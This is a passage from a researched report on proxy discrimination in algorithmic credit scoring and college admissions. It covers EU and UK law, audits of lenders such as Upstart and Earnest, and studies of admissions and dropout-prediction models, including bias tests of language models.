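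Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on "special categories" of data, which include data revealing ethnic origin, religion or health, but not sex or age. In 2022 the CJEU held that these categories cover information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as a spouse's name. If that reasoning extended to postcodes, a lender would need explicit consent or a strong public interest to use them in an automated score. That would extend the ruling considerably, though, because a postcode that reveals a person's group only 80% of the time is weaker evidence than a spouse's name.

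The right to an explanation is more immediately useful. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, describes a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that such a customer is entitled to understand which of their data the company used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

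For the invented lender, a good explanation would be that the applicant scored 13% and would have scored 7% in postcode 0. This would establish proxy use, but it wouldn't show that 80% of the people in postcode 1 are Bs, so the applicant would still need data about other people to prove discrimination.

British law has moved away from this model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, such as a chance to contest the result. The Act keeps strict limits only for special categories of data. The two CJEU rulings came after Brexit and do not bind British courts.

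### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to make developers look for discrimination before anyone complains. It classes systems as high-risk if they assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, decide on admission to education or determine eligibility for public benefits. Companies that build such systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

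The Act does not specify how large a disparity is too large and, as Ceccon and colleagues point out, does not define how to detect bias. It also covers only AI, so DUO's profile, a short list of risk factors that people drew up, might fall outside it, though the ban on indirect discrimination applied to the profile in full.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of these duties.

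| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | Since July 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems that score people | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems already in use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems already in use | Only after a significant change in design |

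The last row matters most for lenders. A bank that puts a credit model into service in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Credit models need regular updating, so how long this exemption lasts depends largely on whether retraining on newer records counts as a significant change.

The change in the first row removes an obstacle to finding proxies. Testing for proxies usually requires data on group membership, and the GDPR restricts data on ethnic origin, religion and health. The original Act made an exception for companies that build high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends that exception to companies that use those systems and to other kinds of AI. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies advised allowing such processing only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports, and the final text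 includes that limit.

A company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It can't give other parties access to the data, which makes it harder to hire an outside auditor, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. If the bias returned after retraining, the company would have to collect the data again. For most uses, the article doesn't require companies to look for bias. A lender that doesn't want to know whether its model is biased can choose not to collect the data until the high-risk rules apply.

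Equality bodies, the public agencies that enforce discrimination law, gain the power to ask the authorities that supervise AI for documentation about a system, and those authorities must get it from the company if necessary. This could eventually help people like Derek Mobley, who can't see Workday's bias tests, but there will be little documentation to request until the rules requiring companies to write it take effect.

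The EU gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had come out by then, on quality management. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. People who want stricter rules can make the same complaint, since nobody has yet settled what a company must do to show that it properly looked for proxies.

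Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Equality Act requires its public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty because it never checked whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The police had relied on the manufacturer, which kept its training data secret. The court did not need proof that the software was biased. Private lenders have no such duty, and an applicant who suspects a lender of using a proxy has to bring a claim for direct or indirect discrimination.

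## What have audits of credit models found?

Outside the mortgage market, US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race, as the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains, so auditors of credit models usually have to estimate it. The CFPB used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers published in 2009. Errors in the estimates affect the gaps that auditors measure, sometimes by a lot.

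### Estimating race from a surname and an address

BISG starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, according to the census. It multiplies each share by the proportion of that group who live in the applicant's area, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With two groups, the formula is

P(B | surname, postcode) = s·b / (s·b + (1 − s)·a)

Here s is the share of people with the surname who are Bs, b is the share of Bs who live in the postcode, and a is the share of As who live there. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Bs. In the invented example, 80% of Bs and 20% of As live in postcode 1. If the applicant lives there, the probability of being a B is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. In postcode 0, it would be 10%.

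The multiplication is only correct if surname and address are unrelated within each group. Greengard and Gelman analyzed the error this assumption causes and proposed using state voter files, which show how surnames and locations go together, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). In its 2014 methodology paper, the CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applicants, whose race lenders do record, and found it more accurate than surname or address alone. Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026) reports that adding up the probabilities in that test overcounted Hispanic applicants by 4%.

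Auditors can either count someone with a 63% probability of being a B as 63% of a B and 37% of an A, or label people as Bs only if their probability reaches a cut-off such as 80%. To compare these methods, suppose surnames in the invented example are unrelated to group. BISG then gives everyone in postcode 1 an 80% probability of being a B and everyone in postcode 0 a 20% probability.

| Who gets a loan | True approval rates, A and B | Estimate with weights | Estimate with labels |
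|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in postcode 0 | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 100% and 0% |
| Everyone with savings | 72% and 48% | 72% and 48% | 80% and 40% |
| Everyone in group A | 100% and 0% | 68% and 32% | 80% and 20% |

The weighted estimates are right for the first two lenders because As and Bs in the same postcode have the same chance of approval. For the lender that approves people by group, they show a gap of 36 points instead of 100, because all the discrimination is between neighbours with identical BISG probabilities. With labels, "B" in this example means "lives in postcode 1", which widens the savings lender's measured gap from 24 points to 40.

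Real surnames carry information about race, so the errors are usually smaller than in this example. McCartan and Fisher describe a correction that reduced the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration from North Carolina's voter file. But the example suggests that a weighted BISG audit will measure the effect of a ZIP code well and understate the effect of a feature that differs between neighbours, such as the college they attended.

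### The same applicant from three colleges

*Educational Redlining* (2020), by the advocacy group Student Borrower Protection Center, tested Upstart with invented applicants, so it did not need to estimate their race. Upstart is an online platform that uses machine learning to assess and price loans for banks, and it considers applicants' education as well as their credit records.

Researchers repeatedly entered the same applicant into Upstart's public rate tool, changing only the college. The applicant was a 24-year-old analyst in New York who earned $50,000, had $5,000 in savings and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt over five years.

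| College | Interest rate | Fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University, a Hispanic-serving institution | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University, a historically Black university | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would pay about $3,500 more than the New York University graduate, but only $583 more with a three-year loan. The Center reported a similar penalty at Wells Fargo, which sold community college students a separate loan with an average quoted rate of 10.87%, compared with 8.22% for students at four-year colleges.

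Changing one feature and seeing whether the price changes is a direct test of proxy use, and Upstart's prices clearly depended on the applicant's college. The test does not show how much more Black borrowers paid on average, or whether college would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. Upstart disputed the Center's conclusions.

Upstart also reported favourable results of its own, in return for a 2017 no-action letter from the CFPB stating that the Bureau did not intend to take action against it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* (2019), Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16% lower on average, with no disparities that needed further analysis. The Center objected that this compared Upstart with a hypothetical lender, when the question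 was whether Upstart treated its own customers differently because of their colleges. Both sets of results could be correct, since a model can lend to more people than a traditional one would and still charge Howard graduates more than they would pay with a degree from a different college.

### What Upstart's monitor found

In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm and its statistical consultants had access to Upstart's data and much of its modelling system, access that outside auditors rarely get.

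Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance exam scores and begun grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for more than 400 colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. For example, if graduates of these colleges earned $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earned $50,000, a minority college whose graduates earned $44,000 would count the same as a college in the other group whose graduates earned $55,000, because both are 10% above their group's average. The monitor did not test whether the changes had reduced any disparity. A lender that adopted the adjustment now might have to answer the Office of Legal Counsel's argument that measures meant to change a racial balance are intentional discrimination.

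The monitor looked for proxies by training separate models to predict borrowers' race from all of Upstart's variables. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.495, compared with 0.434 for random guesses based on each racial group's share. No single variable stood out, so the monitor concluded that Upstart's variables were unlikely to be proxies for race.

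Several limits weaken that evidence. The race labels were BISG estimates, so even a variable that identified race perfectly would have scored below 1, and the models' scores did not improve if they correctly distinguished the races of neighbours with similar surnames. The data also covered only people who had received loans. The monitor warned that a machine-learning model can combine variables internally into a proxy, which its tests could not rule out.

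The test for age worked better because Upstart knew applicants' birth dates. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that F1 rose from 0.062 to 0.557 when models used Upstart's variables to identify borrowers aged 62 or over. The monitor then retrained Upstart's model on younger and older borrowers separately, with and without the variables that revealed age. Removing those variables made predictions slightly worse, so they were not entirely proxies for age. Some of their usefulness could still come from age, which would be enough for proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Upstart limited the risk by capping variables that measure time, so that, for example, a lender might treat all accounts older than ten years alike.

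The monitor found no proxies for race, but it did find a gap in approvals. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for looking for a better model, in early 2021 and again in early 2022. The exact figure was withheld from the public reports. The ratios for women and Hispanic applicants stayed above 0.90, and differences in interest rates were below the monitor's threshold for every group. Whether riskier applicants are refused or charged more depends partly on the bank, because a bank with a low cap on interest rates refuses more of them instead of lending to them at higher rates.

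### The dispute over a fairer model

The monitor then searched for versions of the model with a smaller gap and focused on two. It compared them with Upstart's model using the company's own error measure.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Effect on adverse impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | Better still, with every group at 0.90 or above |
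| Applicants who would accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model is exactly right about every borrower, which the monitor knew was untrue. All three models overpredicted defaults.

The monitor decided how much extra error was acceptable by measuring how much the existing model's average error varied between samples of data. The standard error was 10 points, so there was about a 68% chance that a new test would give a result within 10 points of the reported average. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative within the same range should meet its needs too. Model 2 was within that range, but Model 4 was not.

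Upstart argued that the right method was to compare the two models on the same samples and measure the uncertainty in the difference. This was a good statistical point. If the existing model's errors on five samples are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, and an alternative's are always 3 points higher, the alternative's average error of 103 is within the existing model's range even though the alternative is worse on every sample.

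However, a real difference can be too small to matter. In another test, the monitor trained an ordinary model and a less discriminatory one on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans made in early 2019, and it did better on two of five samples of the later loans. The test wasn't fully independent, because the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to remove.

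Another flaw is that the monitor's range narrows with more testing. With 15 samples instead of five, it would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would only just have qualified. A lender could therefore rule out alternatives by testing more. A better standard would be how much accuracy the lender gives up in other situations. If it keeps using a model whose accuracy has dropped by 5% since development, it can hardly justify rejecting a fairer model over a smaller loss.

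Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so neither alternative came into use. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, wrote that Upstart had accepted nearly all of its recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not the standard for judging alternatives. The monitor warned that if an alternative has to match the existing model exactly, "less discriminatory models may rarely if ever be adopted". This is probably right, because the existing model was built to do as well as possible on the measure used to compare them.

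Upstart offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not check this claim. The company had called approval gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor's results are consistent with that explanation, but the explanation doesn't settle whether Upstart should have used Model 2.

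### A college's default rate as a feature

Earnest, another student lender, used a scorecard for refinancing student loans that gave weight to the cohort default rate, according to an *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. This rate is a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's former students default. Earnest stopped using it in September 2017. The attorney general alleged that using the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected both approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied this but agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million.

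The feature works much like the ZIP-code rating in Mrs Cherry's case. A borrower who has never missed a payment gets a worse score because other people from the same college missed theirs. Regulators knew about the risk well before Earnest launched its refinancing product in 2015. The CFPB warned in 2012 that using these rates could raise costs disproportionately for minority borrowers, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later acted against Sallie Mae Bank for using them.

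The settlement does not specify the size of the gap or how well the feature predicted default. Earnest had chosen its variables and their weights by hand, and the attorney general alleged that it never tested its models for disparate impact. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, Earnest repeated the British medical school's mistake of treating its own past decisions as correct.

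Applicants had little chance of finding out whether their college had counted against them. US lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, but Earnest's staff chose them from a menu that at times left out some of the education variables in the model. When the real reason wasn't on the menu, they picked another one. Someone refused because of their college could therefore have received a letter giving a different reason.

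The settlement required Earnest to test its models every year and keep records of its decisions. Earnest also agreed not to use the default rate or automatically reject people because of their immigration status, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The case relied partly on disparate impact under the federal credit act. Because the CFPB's 2026 rule rejected that theory, a state would be safer relying on its own law.

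### Earlier evidence from mortgages

Mortgage lenders do have to ask about race, so economists can study mortgages without relying on BISG. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, a textbook chapter, discusses four papers that shaped American thinking on the subject. The papers cover loans from the 2010s and the pandemic.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage records to compare default predictions from a traditional statistical model with those from machine-learning methods. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the newer models. In a simulated market, these models increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

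Fuster and his co-authors separated two reasons why this can happen. The first is the proxy effect, which they call triangulation, where a model combines permitted features to infer the forbidden one. The second is flexibility. Suppose default is much more common among people with almost no savings, but savings otherwise matter little. A simple model that fits a straight line spreads the extra risk over everyone with low savings, while a flexible model assigns it to the people with almost none. If more Bs than As have almost no savings, the gap widens without the model inferring anyone's group. The researchers attributed most of the change to flexibility, so a wider gap after a lender adopts machine learning is not in itself evidence of proxies.

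*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studied mortgage prices. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee many American mortgages, bear the credit risk and charge lenders for it according to a fixed grid. If two borrowers in the same cell of the grid pay different rates, credit risk shouldn't explain the difference. The study found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than others with the same risk, a difference that totaled more than $450 million a year. On these loans, the gaps were about as large at online lenders as at other lenders, so automation had not removed them.

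The year before, Bhutta and Hizmo's *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* had found that minority borrowers had higher interest rates but paid less upfront in discount points, the fees that buy a lower rate, and that the two differences offset each other. An audit that compares only interest rates can therefore mislead. This is less of a problem for the Center's test of Upstart, because the Howard graduate had both the higher rate and the higher fee.

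Automation sometimes reduces racial disparities caused by human decisions. Howell and colleagues studied the Paycheck Protection Program, the pandemic scheme in which the government guaranteed loans to small businesses. They found that traditional banks made more of these loans to Black-owned firms when they automated their processing. But the banks bore no credit risk, so the study provides little evidence about models that predict default.

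*How Costly Is Noise?*, a 2021 paper by Blattner and Nelson, offered a different explanation for unequal lending. Credit scores predicted default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files held less information. Someone with a short file may be a very good risk but still get a score close to the average for people with similar files. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approvals. Removing proxies would not help these applicants, because lenders would still have too little information about them. This supports Upstart's basic argument for using extra data, but not its use of any particular feature.

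### A European lender in 2026

Alcarva (2026) provides more recent evidence on the gap between simple and flexible models in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*. He used 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months. None of his initial models used sensitive attributes as inputs.

A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, had an AUC of 0.734. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so random guessing would give 0.5. The regression's adverse impact ratio for the disadvantaged group was 0.67, well below four-fifths. A neural network had a better AUC, 0.792, but a worse adverse impact ratio, 0.58.

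Alcarva then tried several ways to reduce the gap. Reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model when a second model can predict people's group from its output, produced a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. That version ranked applicants more accurately than the logistic regression and had a smaller gap. A lender moving from an older model to machine learning could therefore improve both accuracy and equality, although it would give up some of the neural network's accuracy.

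These numbers come from only one lender. The disadvantaged group is a composite "ethno-socioeconomic subgroup", so a low ratio could reflect ethnicity, poverty or both, and the law treats the two very differently. The logistic regression's average squared error was 0.162, but if 15.2% of people default, giving everyone a score of 15.2% would produce an error of only 0.129. The model may rank people well, but unless the test data had a different default rate, its scores are not accurate probabilities, and a cut-off based on them could refuse too many people or too few.

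The study also doesn't show whether the neural network's gap was wider because it was better at inferring people's group (triangulation) or better at finding people who would not repay (flexibility). Training the same models with group included as an input would help distinguish the two.

### Language models as underwriters

A lender could use an existing language model to assess applications instead of training a model on its own loans. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang tested language models on real mortgage applications, changing the applicant's race and credit score. Models from three leading companies recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and the differences were largest at low credit scores. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates.

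The experiment stated each applicant's race, so it tested for disparate treatment, not for proxies. The instruction might not work as well when only a cue such as dialect implies race, and Hofmann's experiments found bias in that situation. A test for proxies would leave race out and vary the surname, the college or the way an applicant explains a missed payment. The models in the mortgage experiment are also several generations old, and the hiring tests suggest that the direction of bias can change from one generation to the next.

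### Gaps without proxies, and proxies without gaps

The French supervisor of banks and insurers, ACPR (2026), distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination. It stresses that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because identifying discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. Most credit audits measure disparity, and two versions of the invented lender show that this can fall well short of finding a proxy.

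The lender that approves people with savings fails the four-fifths rule without using a proxy. The lender that relies only on the weak clue, which is a proxy, passes the rule because it approves 55% of As and 45% of Bs, a ratio of 0.82.

Testing with invented applicants, as the Center did, would catch the second lender if the auditor thought to vary the clue. But it would also flag savings, because changing an applicant's savings changes the decision too. To distinguish the clue from savings, an auditor has to check whether each feature still predicts repayment within each group, which requires the lender's data on outcomes and reliable information about who belongs to which group.

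The Federal Reserve had both outcomes and demographic data in 2007, because it could match credit records with Social Security data. Upstart's monitor had outcomes and ran the proxy test for age. For race it had only BISG estimates, and it stopped after finding that no variable strongly predicted them. The Center had neither outcomes nor demographic data, and the Earnest settlement reports no such test. It is therefore still unknown whether education data act as a proxy for race in lending, though they clearly changed what some applicants paid.

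## What have audits of admissions and student-success models found?

Colleges use predictive models both before admission and after enrolment. A model can rank applicants so that staff know whose files to read first, or forecast which enrolled students will drop out so that advisers know whom to help. If a model wrongly predicts that someone will fail, an applicant may lose a place, while an enrolled student may get a call from an adviser, which could be useful or insulting.

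### Ranking applicants

GRADE, an early example, scored applicants for graduate study at the University of Texas at Austin, which had begun to receive too many applications for staff to review in the usual way. It learned from past admissions committees' decisions. Reviewers checked the very high and very low scores and spent most of their time on applicants in between. Lee, Harvey and colleagues report in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* that the university dropped GRADE in 2020 amid widespread concern that it reinforced historical biases. Like the British medical school's program, GRADE treated past selectors' choices as correct, so testing its accuracy against those choices could not have settled that concern.

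Because of the pandemic, England cancelled its 2020 A-level exams, which decide most university places, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them. Its algorithm used each student's school as a proxy in predicting their grades. Teachers ranked their students in each subject, and the algorithm gave each school a spread of grades based mainly on its results in earlier years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in previous exams. It then assigned the grades in rank order. If 10% of a school's chemistry students usually got an A, the top two students in a class of 20 would get As and the third would probably get a B, however good she was at chemistry.

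The algorithm lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous, and private schools had more of those classes. The government abandoned the algorithm four days after students received their results. Ofqual had found that the gaps between social groups were much like those of earlier years, as one would expect from a method that copies earlier years. But a student could lose a university place because of how other students at the same school had done, just as Mrs Cherry lost a petrol card because of her neighbours.

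Lee and co-authors provide the most detailed evidence on race, from 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained a model on three years of admissions decisions and used it to rank the 15,540 applicants of the 2022–23 cycle. Staff would read the top 20% first. Since places can run out before staff have read every application, an applicant's rank matters even if every reader is fair. They then removed features and retrained the model. In the table, "minority" covers Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

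| Group | Minority | Low income | Admitted or waitlisted in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16% | 32% | 21% |
| Top pool, all features | 53% | 31% | 47% |
| Top pool, race removed | 20% | 26% | 49% |
| Top pool, race and other background removed | 15% | 16% | 46% |

When race was removed from the model's data, the minority share of the top pool fell by 62%. The other features did little to bring it back, even though past decisions had favoured minority applicants and substitutes for race would have helped the model predict those decisions. The remaining background features, which include sex, income, citizenship, parents' education and type of school, account for only about five points. So whether a model can find an "endless line of proxies" depends on the data. This model did not use transcripts or recommendation letters, which might have revealed more.

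The average test score in the top pool rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. Lee and colleagues conclude that the blind ranking is less diverse but not meaningfully stronger academically. The result is well supported on the measures they had, but those measures are crude. Scores that high cannot differ much, about a third of applicants in the test-optional years submitted no scores, and the "admitted or waitlisted" measure reflects the university's past judgement. The researchers did not observe how the students later performed.

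*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes an earlier simulation that did measure later performance, using a model that predicted college grades for a national sample of teenagers. High school test scores related to college grades differently for Black and white students, so a race-blind model ranked Black applicants in the wrong order. A model that used race could admit more minority students with no loss in average grades. Ignoring race made the predictions less accurate, and some of the harm fell on the group that race-blind rules are supposed to protect.

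Lee and co-authors also retrained their model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same records. The top pool holds 20% of applicants, but only 9% landed in it nearly every time, and another 31% moved in and out depending on the sample. When the model did not use race, 5% were reliably in and 42% moved in and out. More than half of the applicants in any one top pool were therefore there partly by chance.

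### Forecasting which students will fail

Some student-success software used race directly rather than through a proxy. In 2021 the news site The Markup obtained documents from large public universities that bought risk scores from the company EAB, and found that several of the models treated race as a high-impact predictor. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the software labelled Black men high risk nearly four times as often as white men. Texas A&M removed race from its model soon after the story appeared.

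In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara and colleagues (2024) trained common types of model to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school, then measured the models' errors. Their data came from a national survey that followed about 15,000 students.

| Error | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates whom the models expected to fail | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
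| Non-graduates whom the models expected to succeed | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |

If a college used these predictions for admission, the top row would matter most, because Black and Hispanic applicants who would have succeeded would lose places. If advisers used them to decide whom to help, the bottom row would matter more, because they would overlook about two-thirds of the white students who were going to fail but only a third of such Black students. Unequal graduation rates produce part of both gaps, as Chouldechova's equation predicts, so the table alone can't show how much of each gap comes from proxies.

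Models trained only on behaviour have similar problems. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reviews an audit by Rzepka of three models that predicted dropout from the clicks of more than 52,000 online learners. All three showed notable bias related to characteristics such as gender, first language and parents' education.

Wisconsin ran the largest public test of whether such forecasts help. Starting in the early 2010s, the state gave every pupil in grades 6 to 9 a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating from high school on time, using inputs that included race and family income. The Markup reported in 2023 that the state's own analysis had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white ones. A false alarm was a warning about a pupil who went on to graduate on time. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's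 Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a former pupil who said that listing children as high risk means "you're already labeling them".

False alarms would do little harm if warnings led to help that worked. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of data from the state's early warning system. Its scores ranked pupils accurately by dropout risk. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that the warnings had no effect.

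They also argued that the state could have directed help equally well using only pupils' schools and districts. Dropout in Wisconsin follows inequality between places so closely that Perdomo and colleagues questioned the "marginal value of individual predictions". Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools is also a more practical way to raise graduation rates. The school a pupil attends can still act as a proxy for race, because Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated. But under this approach no individual pupil is labeled, and everyone at a chosen school gets help.

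The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the scores on October 12, 2023. Its web page still described them as unavailable in 2026.

The most recent audit, *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), concerns a public college in Ontario that buys its risk model and can't see inside it. The researchers had 168,550 first-semester records but no access to the vendor's system, so they built a similar model from the college's data, with 46 features that included age, gender and part of the postal code. They then tried six published methods for adjusting the copy's results without looking inside it.

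The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. In two cases, the researchers' versions of the methods favoured groups that were already ahead, because those versions treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students, for instance, made up 42% of the records but had the highest predicted success. The college's data also put everyone whose gender was not recorded as male or female into one category of 154 people, too few for any method to work reliably for them.

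McConvey and colleagues call the result fairness theatre because the figures on the college's dashboard converge while the students whom advisers miss are no better off. Their copy of the vendor's model may not make the same errors as the original, so the exact rates mean little outside the study. The mistake about group size would carry over, since a college that can't inspect a model has to guess who it disadvantages. The model's target is also questionable, because the college counts anyone who transfers to another institution as unsuccessful, along with people who fail their courses or run out of money.

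### Software that reads essays

Application essays can reveal an applicant's background. Lee and co-authors cite work in which fairly simple language software could distinguish richer applicants' essays from poorer applicants', and men's from women's. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) describes models trained to infer from an essay whether the applicant attended a private school and whether their parents went to college.

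*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested GPT-4o on more than 25,000 argumentative essays that students wrote as school assignments, not college applications. The model could often infer whether English was the writer's first language. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it identified them correctly than when it did not. This is roughly the pattern that proxy use would produce, but essays with more signs of a second language may also be harder to score for other reasons.

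Bias can also favour disadvantaged applicants. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, gave four open-weight models 30,000 invented applicant profiles. When academic records were the same, the models consistently favoured applicants from poorer families. The preference grew when the models had to explain their decisions, and they cited hardship as a reason. A college should know about this preference, whether it welcomes or forbids it. The preference may not last, since *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites student-selection tests in which the size and even the direction of bias changed between model versions.

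Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied an institution that explicitly prohibited AI. Most applicants in the 2025 cycle still submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI. The quality of the writing had improved since ChatGPT appeared, but applicants with AI-written essays were admitted less often than comparable applicants without them. In an experiment, admissions officers could often recognise AI writing, and they marked down essays they believed were AI-generated. Suspected AI use could become a proxy for group membership if officers suspect some groups more readily, but the published summary gives no figures by group.

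### When the proxy helps minority applicants

Since 2023, the most heated American arguments about proxies have concerned criteria that raise minority enrolment. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority objected that the programmes lacked measurable objectives, counted race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end point.

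The Court left one exception, which lets a university consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, "be it through discrimination, inspiration, or otherwise", as long as it judges them as individuals. The majority warned that what "cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", and that universities must not use essays to rebuild the banned system.

It is hard to separate rewarding a trait from using race as a proxy for it. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives the example of a Native American applicant who has overcome discrimination. The university may give credit for the courage shown in the essay, but not for being Native American on the theory that Native Americans tend to be courageous. That is a stereotype, and an unnecessary one when the essay already shows courage. A human reader can at least try to keep the two apart.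 If a university gives the essay to a language model that can infer the writer's background, it will struggle to show whether the model rewarded courage or race. It could test this by changing only the racial details and keeping the obstacle and the writing the same.

Lawyers disagree about what else the ruling covers. Kohler-Hausmann writes in *What Did SFFA Ban?* that "nobody knows what, precisely, has been banned". Krishnamurthi and Salib think it may change little in practice, according to The Regulatory Review's summary of their article, *Will Students for Fair Admissions End Affirmative Action?* (2024). Challengers have to prove intent, and statistics about who got in are not enough. This requirement makes it hard for people rejected by a race-blind model to win a discrimination claim, and it would protect universities from challengers too.

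*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* concerned neutral admissions criteria at Thomas Jefferson, a selective public high school in Virginia. In 2020 the school board dropped the entrance exam, reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school and gave extra credit for circumstances such as poverty. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal judge ruled for the parents who sued, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in 2023. The appeals court considered only success rates under the new policy. Asian Americans made up about 49% of applicants and received 54% of offers, so the court found that the policy had not harmed them as a group. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

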